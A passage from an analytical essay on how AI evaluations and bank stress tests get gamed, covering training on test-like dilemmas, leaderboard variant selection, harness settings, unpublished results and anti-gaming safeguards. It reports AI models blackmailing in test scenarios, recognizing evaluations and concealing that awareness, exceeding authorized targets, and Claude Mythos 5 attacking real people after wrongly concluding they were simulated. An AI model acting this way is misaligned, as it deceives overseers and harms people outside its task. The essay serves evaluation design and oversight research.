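
The researchers had Claude write thousands of similar dilemmas, in which the model had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept only the responses in which the model behaved well, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. In another version, they added instructions that led the model to reason about ethics in its responses, then removed the instructions before training. They also tried material in which a person faced the dilemma and the model gave advice.

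| Training material | Amount | Misbehavior in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

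(A token is a word or part of a word.) The last two methods worked equally well judging by test scores alone, although the advice needed 1/28 as much data.

The models differed on a separate set of automated audits, which covered a broader range of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve the audit results. The model trained on advice showed the least misaligned behavior overall. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on cases like the test can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

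Anthropic had trained two of its commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, partly on such dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. The near-zero score made its conduct look better than it was, which meets the definition of gaming even though the researchers were trying to fix a fault. Anthropic itself disclosed the problem.

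Other training material that didn't resemble the test also improved behavior. The researchers trained a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They also added descriptions of tools to ordinary training conversations about harmful requests. The model never needed the tools, but scores on the three scenarios improved slightly faster than without the descriptions.

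Differences in response quality weaken the comparison between dilemmas and advice. Claude rewrote every advice response to fit the constitution more closely, and when the researchers skipped that step, misbehavior was 19% instead of about 1%. Much of the benefit therefore came from improving the responses rather than from their subject. Training on dilemma responses rewritten with the same care might also have produced better audit results.

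The researchers also compared many versions of their training data on the same three scenarios, so some of the success at 1% could reflect the repeated selection described earlier. The audits are less exposed to this problem if the team didn't use them to choose the data, but they too cover a limited range of situations, and Anthropic ran them on its own models. The finding is still credible because the experiments and Sonnet 4.5's behavior both support it. It also counts against Anthropic's own earlier method.

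### When practice builds real ability

Practicing for a test isn't always gaming it. A student who works through old exam papers usually learns some of the subject, and the models that overfitted to GSM8k could still solve arithmetic problems they hadn't seen. A developer accused of training toward a test can fairly reply that its model has become better at what the test measures.

Comparing a model's scores on public and fresh questions can detect memory of particular questions, but it can miss a model that has learned the general style of a test. Kutasov and colleagues didn't train on the three scenarios they used for measurement, so those scenarios were already fresh in that sense. New scenarios of the same kind would probably have given similarly low rates, leaving a gap close to zero. Only the audits, which were less like the training material, showed that the improvement was narrow.

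An evaluator therefore also needs to measure performance on tasks that don't resemble the test. Suppose a developer gives a model practice for a public test of legal research, with these results:

| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Public test | 60% | 80% |
| Fresh questions in the same style | 60% | 72% |
| Research that lawyers judge usable | 40% | 41% |

Of the 20 points gained on the public test, 12 carried over to new questions, so the model didn't just memorize answers. But its work for lawyers barely improved. If the lawyers' judgments are reliable, the model mostly got better at this style of question. If the last row had risen from 40% to 52%, the developer could have argued strongly that the practice built real ability.

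Even then, the model might have improved for some other reason, such as additional training on law in general. The best evidence would come from training two copies of the same model, one on the practice material and the other on an equal amount of ordinary legal text. If the first copy did more useful work for lawyers, the practice material would explain the difference. Outsiders usually can't run this experiment, because it requires the developer's model, data and computing power.

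A model may score low on a dangerous capability because it has learned to refuse the whole subject, in which case new questions won't help. An evaluator could briefly retrain a copy to stop refusing, using material that contains no dangerous knowledge. If the copy then scored high, that would show the original model already had the knowledge.

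## Choosing what evaluators see and what is published

A developer can also change its model's score without training the model on anything like the test. The developer chooses which version of the model evaluators receive, which filters and tools run with it, how much effort goes into drawing out its abilities, and which results to publish. European banks had similar freedom when they chose among defensible loss models. Even an honest developer has to make these choices, and may make them in ways that happen to help the score.

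### The Llama 4 that Meta entered

In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick, which had done well on Chatbot Arena, LMArena's public leaderboard. A visitor to the site types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into scores with a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. If *A* and *B* are the scores of two models, then

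Chance that the first model wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*) ÷ 400))

A model with a lead of 100 points should win 64% of the time.

Meta had entered a version named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which differed from the one it released for download. After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In them, the experimental version gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena also added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

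Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions and had optimized this one for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customized versions, and that the model's name included the word "experimental". In a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to please human voters. LMArena then updated its policies.

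Meta may not have broken a rule, but the score people looked up was for a model they couldn't download. That fits the definition of gaming whether or not Meta meant to mislead anyone.

### The best of 27 variants

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions that Meta tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 2 million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 private variants on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. LMArena published scores only for models that the public could use, so a developer could test many variants, release the best one and leave the other scores unpublished.

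This helps the developer even if all the variants are equally good. Each score equals the model's true level plus some noise, because a different set of visitors would have voted differently. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a single score has a 97.7% chance of landing less than two standard deviations above the true level. The chance that all 27 scores do so is

0.977²⁷ ≈ 0.53

The best of the 27 is therefore about two standard deviations too high on average, and the chance that it is more than two too high is nearly half.

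How many points this is worth depends on the number of votes. For evenly matched models, ignoring ties, the standard deviation of the noise is about 347 ÷ √*n* points after *n* votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
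| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few variants, so even a small company could gain if it knew the option existed.

Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real leaderboard. They entered the same model twice without telling LMArena, and the two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Chatbot Arena, so they had an interest in the outcome, but anyone with the same access could repeat the experiment.

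### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes both the size of the effect and the charge of favoritism. LMArena is mostly right about the size. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing but report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

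LMArena also says, correctly, that the scores of the two identical copies have overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference is ordinary noise. The objection still holds, because a developer that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

Visitors keep voting after the release, which shrinks the error in a model's score. A score that is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes will be about 5.5 points too high after 6,000 and about 1 point too high after 30,000. But the error is largest at launch, when journalists and customers pay the most attention. LMArena now plans to mark a score as "provisional" until it has collected 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer tested more than 10 variants at once. A developer that tests exactly 10 avoids the label and still gets about three-quarters of the benefit of testing 27.

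LMArena adds that any large gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is useful. This is a fair defense when the variants really differ and the developer releases the one it picked. The 38-point difference between Cohere's two versions is probably too large to be only noise, so choosing the higher one would have given users a model that voters preferred. The defense doesn't cover Llama 4, because users got a different version from the one the developer picked.

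The charge of favoritism is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic groups and infer that LMArena had told only some developers about private testing. LMArena replies that its policy has been public since March 2024, that anyone may submit as many variants as LMArena can handle, and that it helped Cohere itself test nine models before release.

Private testing also gives a developer more of the visitors' requests to train on. When Singh and colleagues tested three variants instead of one, the share of requests they could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they found that using training data that was 70% Arena material, rather than none, raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge,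 so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

In a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer could use the same selection to get a lower score. It might have 27 versions of a model that each solve half of all hacking problems of a certain kind. On a test with 100 such problems, their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so the lowest would be only about 40% on average. A developer rarely has that many finished candidates, but even the lower of two scores would be about 3 points too low on average.

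### How much the set-up can change a score

An AI model takes a test through software, often called a harness, that passes it the questions, gives it tools and determines what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, shows how much the harness can matter.

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, although the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff found two causes by reading records of the games. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages when the record became too long, so the model lost track of its earlier moves.

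OpenAI then ran the model on the public games without retraining it, using the settings from its own products, which keep the model's reasoning and summarize old messages. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, now reports results for some models with two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarizes long conversations. The figures for the later models in this table come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

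| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The higher score didn't require a bigger budget. The GPT-6 Astra run cost $19,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it.

The harness can change which model comes first. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. But in ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, Fable has 97.7% and GPT-6.2 has 100%. Each company could truthfully say that its model was ahead.

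Which harness is better depends on what the evaluation is for. A standard harness treats every developer alike and makes a model's weaknesses easier to see, which was ARC Prize's reason for using one. But a customer who wants to know what the model can do in a finished product learns more from results with the adapter, because OpenAI's products use similar settings.

Comparing the two kinds of score with each other is misleading. ARC Prize's table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8% and GPT-6 at 99.9%, an apparent gain of 92 points in two months. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of 55 points if the harness hadn't changed. That is still a very large gain, but about 37 of the 92 points came from the adapter.

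### Why weak elicitation flatters a developer

OpenAI found the two settings because the low score puzzled its staff, who had a reason to look for a fault. In a test of dangerous capabilities, where a developer prefers a low score, the same settings could go unnoticed for months. The developer would then report 13.3% for a model that could score 38.3%, which might keep the model below a threshold for extra protections.

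The developer can publish biased results without testing badly on purpose. Suppose a model's true score on a test is 40%, and half of all first runs of the test contain a fault that lowers the score to 15%. On a test of programming, where the developer wants a high score, its engineers investigate every score of 15%, fix the fault and report 40%. On a test of hacking, where it wants a low score, they accept the 15%. Over many tests, the developer's reports would average 40% for programming and 27.5% for hacking, even if every engineer believed each result. Engineers would do the opposite with faults that raise a score, and fixing only those faults on hacking tests would lower the hacking average.

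OpenAI measured how settings affected performance on puzzle games, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a test of a dangerous ability. A long break-in is like the games in that the attacker has to remember what has already failed. A multiple-choice quiz about viruses has no such history, so preserving earlier reasoning would probably do little, though other help, such as access to scientific papers, might matter.

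Evaluators should test a model with settings at least as strong as those in the developer's own products. If customers get a model that remembers its reasoning, a test without that memory measures a less capable system than the one the developer sells. A developer can fairly object that evaluators could always try one more tool, and that some combinations are beyond any realistic attacker, so evaluators should report what they tried.

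### Safeguards that may have been off

Outside evaluators can also test a model in a configuration different from the one most people use. Before the November 2026 US midterms, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the October results. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four, and ChatGPT one in ten.

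Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the interface for software developers rather than the consumer website. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the website. McQue (2026) reported the dispute for the US broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

Anthropic's explanation is possible, but only if the error rates of the two interfaces were very different. If each interface had handled half the questions and the website's error rate had been 10%, the developer interface's rate would have had to be 57% to produce an overall rate of one in three. The nonprofit's reply makes such a gap unlikely, though it too has a stake in defending its test. Publishing separate error rates for the two interfaces would resolve most of the dispute.

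Even if the safeguards were off, the result would matter to some voters, because other companies build chatbots on the developer interface and their users may get the same kind of answers the test produced.

Anthropic's own account, *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), is more favorable. One section is titled "Our safeguards pointed people to reliable sources, and misuse remained rare". This is consistent with the outside test, because a chatbot can direct a voter to an official website and still give the wrong deadline. But someone who read only Anthropic's account would get a very different impression of how Claude handled the election from someone who read only the outside test.

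Differences in safeguards can also distort a comparison between two models from the same company. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it described a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time "without production safeguards" and that Astra never did. The sentence gives this condition only for Sol. If Astra also ran without safeguards, the model itself improved greatly, but if it ran with them, some of the difference could come from filters that would have helped Sol too.

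### Results that stay unpublished

Leaving out results can mislead readers even when every published number is accurate. A developer might compare a new model with an equally capable predecessor on ten tests. If the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the five best results will show an average gain of about 2.2 points. The developer could show a false improvement by publishing only those five. On tests of dangerous capabilities, it would publish the five lowest scores instead.

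A developer can also choose which set-up's score to advertise. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that ARC Prize published a score of 62.7% on the same day. Readers could find the lower score because an outside organization controlled the test. If OpenAI had run a private test with two harnesses and published only the higher score, only its staff would know about the other.

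Outside reviewers don't always have that independence. In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses the part of Anthropic's August report that covers dangerous behavior by its models. The reviewers disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its comments but kept all their conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they expect different terms in future.

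There is no sign that Anthropic misused its veto here, and METR's disclosure makes this review more credible. But a right to veto generally makes a published review weaker evidence, because readers never learn about the reviews a developer blocked. Suppose ten developers each commission a review, and the four that receive critical reviews block them. The public would see six favorable reviews and might conclude that every developer was doing well.

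A safety report can also include how often something happens but leave out how much it matters. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post from November, makes this criticism of the report that accompanied Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and, in 43% of them, found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%.

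According to cheema, Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model's behavior look better or worse, or by how much. This is one person's reading of one report, so it can't establish how common such omissions are. The criticism is still good, because the importance of the 43% depends on what the model would otherwise have done. If recognizing the test only changed the wording of a harmless answer, the figure hardly matters, but if it stopped the model from doing something dangerous, the audit result is much too favorable. Anthropic published the 43% voluntarily, and a developer that had never measured it would not have faced this criticism.

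### When a model recognizes the test

Even if a developer submits the version it sells, uses the best tools available and publishes every result, the score could be misleading because of evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently. This is a separate problem from gaming by the developer because it can arise without the developer intending it. Models can learn to recognize tests from text that discusses them, and many test scenarios look artificial.

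In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives this figure from the research AISI announced in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, and one that does may behave as it would anyway. Anthropic asks Claude to act consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The 96% figure therefore doesn't prove that the model's good results are false, but it makes them much harder to interpret, because the evaluators have almost no runs in which the model showed no sign of suspicion.

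In a test with 1,000 runs, only about 40 would show no sign of the model considering whether it was being tested. If the model behaved well in all 1,000, the usual 95% upper limit on its rate of misbehavior would be 0.3%. Based on those 40 alone, the limit would be about 7%. The evaluators could then be confident in the model's good behavior only when it considers whether it is being tested.

The missing piece of information is how often the model has the same suspicion in real use. Take the earlier example of a model that misbehaves 5% of the time, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96% of the test runs, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.2%. Its behavior with customers could be much worse or just as good:

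| Share of real tasks in which it suspects a test | Misbehavior in real use |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 96% | 0.2% |

A model that always suspects it is being tested behaves as safely in use as in the test, at least until it gets better at telling the two apart. AISI studied this ability in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants. The study checked whether the models would sabotage safety research, and also analyzed how well they could distinguish an evaluation from real deployment.

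Evaluators can't rely on a model's outputs to show whether it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US think tank IAPS, reports that in earlier AISI tests Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%, so an evaluator who read only the models' outputs would have thought that awareness was declining. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that such awareness increasingly affects tests in which evaluators see only a model's outputs.

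Suspicion of being tested can also make a result look worse, because a model that believes nothing in a test is real may do things it would otherwise avoid. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated.

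Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss such results because the model thought it was only a test, as a developer might want to do. Their experiments support this advice. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Its belief that the targets were simulated therefore can't fully explain its behavior, and a model that makes this mistake in a test could also make it in real use.

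Newer models did better in the investigation of the July incident, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved the newer models, or they may have been more aware of being evaluated. Either could produce the same good scores, so evaluators can't tell which explanation is right from a higher score on the same test.

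## Features of a test regime that limit gaming

Gaming pays when the gain from a better result exceeds the cost of the change plus the expected penalty:

*s* × *v* > *c* + *d* × *f*

The gain is *s*, the improvement that gaming is likely to produce in the result, multiplied by *v*, the value of each unit of improvement. Three variables count against gaming: *c*, the cost of the change; *d*, the chance that someone detects it; and *f*, the penalty.

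In the one-day share sale, *s* was $1.5bn of projected loss and *v* was at most 10 cents a year per dollar, so the gain was up to $150m a year. If the sale costs the bank $10m and supervisors have a 10% chance of detecting it, the penalty would have to be about $1.4bn to cancel a gain that large. A supervisor that won't impose such a penalty has to change one of the other terms.

| Feature of the test regime | Terms it changes |
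|---|---|
| Unknown measurement date | Raises *c* if the bank hides its assets throughout, lowers *s* if it guesses the date |
| Fresh or held-out questions | Lowers *s* |
| Several tests, with the worst result counted | Lowers *s* |
| Tests run by the tester | Lowers *s*, raises *d* |
| Check that the tested model is the deployed one | Raises *c* and *d* |
| Observation after release | Raises *d* |
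| Signed statements with penalties | Raises *f* |
| Lower stakes | Lowers *v* |

The condition describes a deliberate choice, but a bank's lending desks can also drift toward loans that do well in the supervisor's model without anyone making this calculation. Penalties do little to prevent this kind of gaming, while a feature that lowers *s* works whether or not the gaming is deliberate.

### An unknown measurement date

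The Federal Reserve doesn't announce the date of the global market shock in advance, to try to stop banks from window dressing their trading books. Until 2017 it chose a date between January 1 and March 1 of the test year. It concluded that banks were still gaming this period, and in 2018 it moved the start back to October 1 of the previous year. According to *In stress-test window-dressing, timing is everything*, the longer period made window dressing more complex and costly but apparently didn't eliminate it.

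The longer the window, the longer a bank has to keep its shares off its books to be sure of hiding them. The illustrative figures below assume that a bank swaps $10bn of shares for bonds at 20 basis points a year, which is how much the cost of such swaps rises before the fourth quarter. The last column adds the return the bank gives up if the shares would have earned 5% a year more than the bonds.

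| Time off the books | Cost at 0.2% a year | Cost including the lost return |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $3.3m | $87m |
| 5 months | $8.3m | $217m |
| 12 months | $20m | $520m |

If the test marks shares down by 30%, the swap removes $3bn of projected loss, which is worth up to $300m a year to the bank. The 20 basis points alone wouldn't deter the bank under any of these windows. Once the lost return is included, the swap can still be profitable over two or five months but not over twelve. The 5% is arguably a reward for risk the bank no longer bears, so losing it isn't a pure cost. Even so, a bank that sheds the risk for a whole year mostly deserves its better result, because it has reduced its risk for that year.

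The bank could also hide its shares for a single week and hope to guess the right one. If every week in a five-month window is equally likely, its chance is about 1 in 22, and the expected gain falls from $300m to $14m. That is 0.14% of the amount swapped, and trading in and out could well cost more.

This protection depends on a date that banks can't predict. The Federal Reserve used October 11, 2024 for the 2025 test and October 17, 2025 for the 2026 test. Both were Fridays in mid-October, although the window ran until March 1. If dates were drawn evenly from the window, the second would fall that close to the first's calendar date about 9% of the time, so this could be chance. But the Federal Reserve acknowledges that its selection process shortens the window in practice, and a bank that had noticed the pattern would know which weeks to try first.

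The Federal Reserve also typically tells banks the date about two weeks after it has passed, so that they keep the necessary data. Once a bank knows the date, it can take its shares back. If the date is equally likely to fall anywhere in the five months, the bank has to hide its shares for only about three months on average, and at 20 basis points it pays $5m instead of $8.3m. The full-year window in the 2025 proposal would have the same weakness, and the bank would have to hide its shares for about six and a half months on average. The Federal Reserve could remove this weakness by waiting until October 15, the proposed deadline, to tell banks the date, but banks would then have to store their positions for every possible date.

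A wide window also makes the data older. For the 2028 test, the proposed window would open on October 1, 2026, almost 21 months before the results come out. Under the previous rule, the positions could be at most nine months old. The Federal Reserve accepts that moving the jump-off date to September 30 would also make the rest of the balance-sheet data three months older. It argues that a full year of possible market-shock dates would let the test capture a broader range of market risks.

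Banks unsure of the date may avoid holding shares for months, which could affect markets. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, suggested that the market shock was one of several causes of the severe volatility in the repo market in September 2019. This is weak evidence, because the group represents banks that would like an easier test, and the window for the next test hadn't yet opened.

The EBA also proposed a floating date in June 2019. Its tests had always applied the market shock to positions on December 31, and in the 2018 test, projected trading losses took 0.89 percentage points off EU banks' combined CET1 ratio, according to *How banks rode out the EU stress tests’ market shock in 2018*. For the 2020 test, the EBA wanted to choose any day from September 1 to December 31.

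The idea of a floating date seems to have been dropped within months. The EBA's final methodology, *2020 EU-wide stress test*, uses year-end 2019 figures. The EBA's answers to common questions, also titled *2020 EU-wide stress test* (2020), describe a revised definition of trading income as the main change for market risk and don't mention a floating date. The EBA then postponed the test because of the pandemic, and the 2021 test again used year-end figures, as Management Solutions reported.

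Risk.net had called the proposal a half-solution at best, because European banks could still take risky assets from US banks in years without an EU test. It suggested aligning the two test cycles, perhaps to the same date. If both banks in a swap are tested on the same day, the swap reduces one bank's loss in the test by increasing the other's, and the bank taking the shares will charge for the extra capital. But aligned dates would not stop banks from selling risky assets to investment funds, which take no stress test, as the German banks in the 2013 review did with their risky bonds.

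Hiding the tester's identity does much more to limit gaming of AI evaluations than hiding the test date. A developer that recognizes the evaluator's account can apply strict filters to that account alone, on any date and at almost no cost. If evaluators buy access through ordinary accounts and mix their test requests with ordinary ones, the developer can be sure of passing only by applying the strict filters to every customer, which would strengthen its safeguards. Evaluators can use this method only after the model is released. Developers also watch for accounts that send many harmful requests and may block them, so evaluators might need legal protection and many accounts.

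### Fresh questions and held-out tests

A held-out test lowers *s* because the developer cannot train on its specific questions. The fresh arithmetic problems in GSM1k exposed some inflated scores. But Anthropic's practice dilemmas improved results even on new scenarios of the same kind, so evaluators need questions that differ from the training material in form as well as detail.

The questions are hard to keep secret because a commercial model usually runs on the developer's servers, so the developer receives each question the first time an evaluator asks it. ARC Prize deals with this by keeping separate hidden sets, one for testing commercial models over the internet and another for a contest whose entries run offline. An evaluator could also run the model's weights on its own hardware, or have the developer sign a contract not to store the questions. The contract is cheaper, but outsiders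 can't easily check compliance, which was also true of OpenAI's verbal promise not to train on FrontierMath.

A developer that submits 27 versions of a model and learns every score can pick one that scored well by luck, without seeing any of the questions. The evaluator can prevent this by limiting the number of submissions or by reporting only whether a model exceeded the threshold.

Writing new questions is expensive but usually affordable given the stakes. If an expert question costs $2,000, including review, a new set of 500 costs $1m. The 30-day release delay in the earlier example costs the developer up to $90m.

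Undetected errors, like those in FrontierMath, are a more serious drawback of keeping questions secret, because outsiders can't see the questions to correct them. An evaluator can publish each set of questions after retiring it, so that critics can find mistakes for the evaluator to avoid in the next set.

The stress test uses a new scenario every year, but now that the Federal Reserve has published its models, banks know most of the rest of the test in advance. Keeping the models secret would be the closest equivalent to using held-out questions in an AI evaluation, though in Leitner and Williams's theory secrecy works badly when very different banks face the same threshold.

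### Several tests, with the worst result counted

When only the worst of several results counts, a bank has to game all of them. The Federal Reserve will count only the worse result from its two market shocks, and its 2025 proposal also asked whether to apply the shock on more than one date. Suppose it drew two secret dates independently from the same 22 weeks. A bank that hid its shares for one week would succeed only if both dates fell in that week, a chance of 1 in 484. The expected gain from the $10bn swap would fall from $14m to about $0.6m, and the data would be barely more out of date.

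A regulator can limit gaming by counting the worst result from several teams' tests. In a test of dangerous capabilities, that is the highest score. Suppose a developer's own hacking test gives 13%, while two outside teams using their own methods get 31% and 38%. If the regulator counts 38%, the developer gains nothing from testing weakly. This also protects against honest mistakes, because only one of the three teams has to find the right settings.

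The rule does make results harsher by chance. If three equally good tests each have a standard error of 3 points, the highest of the three scores will be about 2.5 points too high on average. A regulator can allow for this by raising the threshold slightly. A faulty test is harder to allow for, since one out of three is enough to hold back a safe model. Developers would need a way to appeal, and they would appeal only the errors that hurt them, as Barr says of banks.

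Extra tests add little if the same trick works on all of them, as it could have on the two similar recessions in the 2014 stress test. Three conduct tests with equally artificial scenarios would also add little, because a model that recognized one as a test would probably recognize the others.

### Tests run by the tester

A developer that runs its own evaluation chooses how many attempts to allow, which tools to provide and which runs to report. An outside tester takes over those choices, which lowers *s*. A tester who can also read training records and talk to engineers is more likely to discover gaming, which raises *d*. In the EU stress test, banks run their own models, and supervisors partly fill the outside tester's role by challenging the results.

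The EU's code of practice has the most detailed terms for testing AI. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the independent tests if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they looked for suitable evaluators and couldn't find any. Elicitation has to be at least state of the art, and strong enough to match what realistic attackers could do and the tools customers are likely to use with the model.

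Under those terms, a developer whose products preserve the model's reasoning could not justify a test that deletes that reasoning after every move. The exceptions are weaker because the developer first decides whether its new model is similar enough to an old one, and it benefits from deciding that it is.

Under the White House accord, companies hire their own auditors. An auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce this incentive by assigning auditors to companies and rotating them every few years, but the accord requires neither.

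Other proposals would put evaluators inside the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that included this, along with mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. The draft SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators. An evaluator inside OpenAI, for example, could have checked whether its researchers used the FrontierMath solutions.

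Evaluators who work inside a company for years may come to share its view of the risks or hope for a job there. Giving more people access to a model's weights and training methods makes theft easier. Both problems are good reasons to rotate the evaluators and restrict what they can copy, but they don't outweigh the value of letting evaluators see failed runs and unreleased versions.

An independent tester can still get a flattering result, because the developer's staff know the model best and may be the only people who notice a bad setting, as OpenAI's staff did on ARC-AGI-3. The developer should therefore have to supply its best tools and settings, and the tester should decide how to use them and what to publish.

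### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

The simplest way to game a safeguards test is to give evaluators a safer version of the model than customers get. If the developer has to sell the version it submitted, strict filters will drive away customers, which raises *c*. The developer can then get a good result only if its product has the same safeguards.

The developer would have to record a hash of the weights, along with the instructions, filters and tools that ran with them during the test. An evaluator can check from outside whether the public version uses the same ones by sending identical requests to it and to the tested version and comparing the responses.

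Suppose the tested version refuses 99% of harmful requests and the public version refuses 90%. With 200 requests to each, the 9-point difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 requests to each, the standard error is 4.5 points and the evidence is borderline. A few hundred requests are therefore enough to detect a difference this large, but detecting a 1-point difference would take many thousands.

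LMArena compared the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick only after people complained. A routine check at release would have exposed the difference before the higher score influenced anyone.

Developers often change their products for good reasons, such as to block a newly discovered attack. Requiring the released product to match the tested one exactly would discourage these changes, because each one would need a new test. A regulator could instead let developers tighten safeguards without retesting and require a new test only when they loosen safeguards, add powerful tools or change the model's weights. The regulator would also need to decide which product to test, since a consumer website and an interface for software developers may have different safeguards.

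Supervisors could do the equivalent for banks by comparing the balance sheet on the test date with the balance sheet on other days. US banks already report much of their stress test data quarterly or monthly. Supervisors could also use a bank's average holding over the quarter for assets that it can trade quickly. If a bank removed $5bn of shares for one of the quarter's 63 trading days, its average holding would fall by only $0.08bn.

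### Observation after release

Regulators can find out whether banks' loss projections were accurate only in a severe recession, which may come once a decade or less often. An AI model may perform millions of real tasks in its first days of use, so evaluators can find out much sooner whether a test result was misleading.

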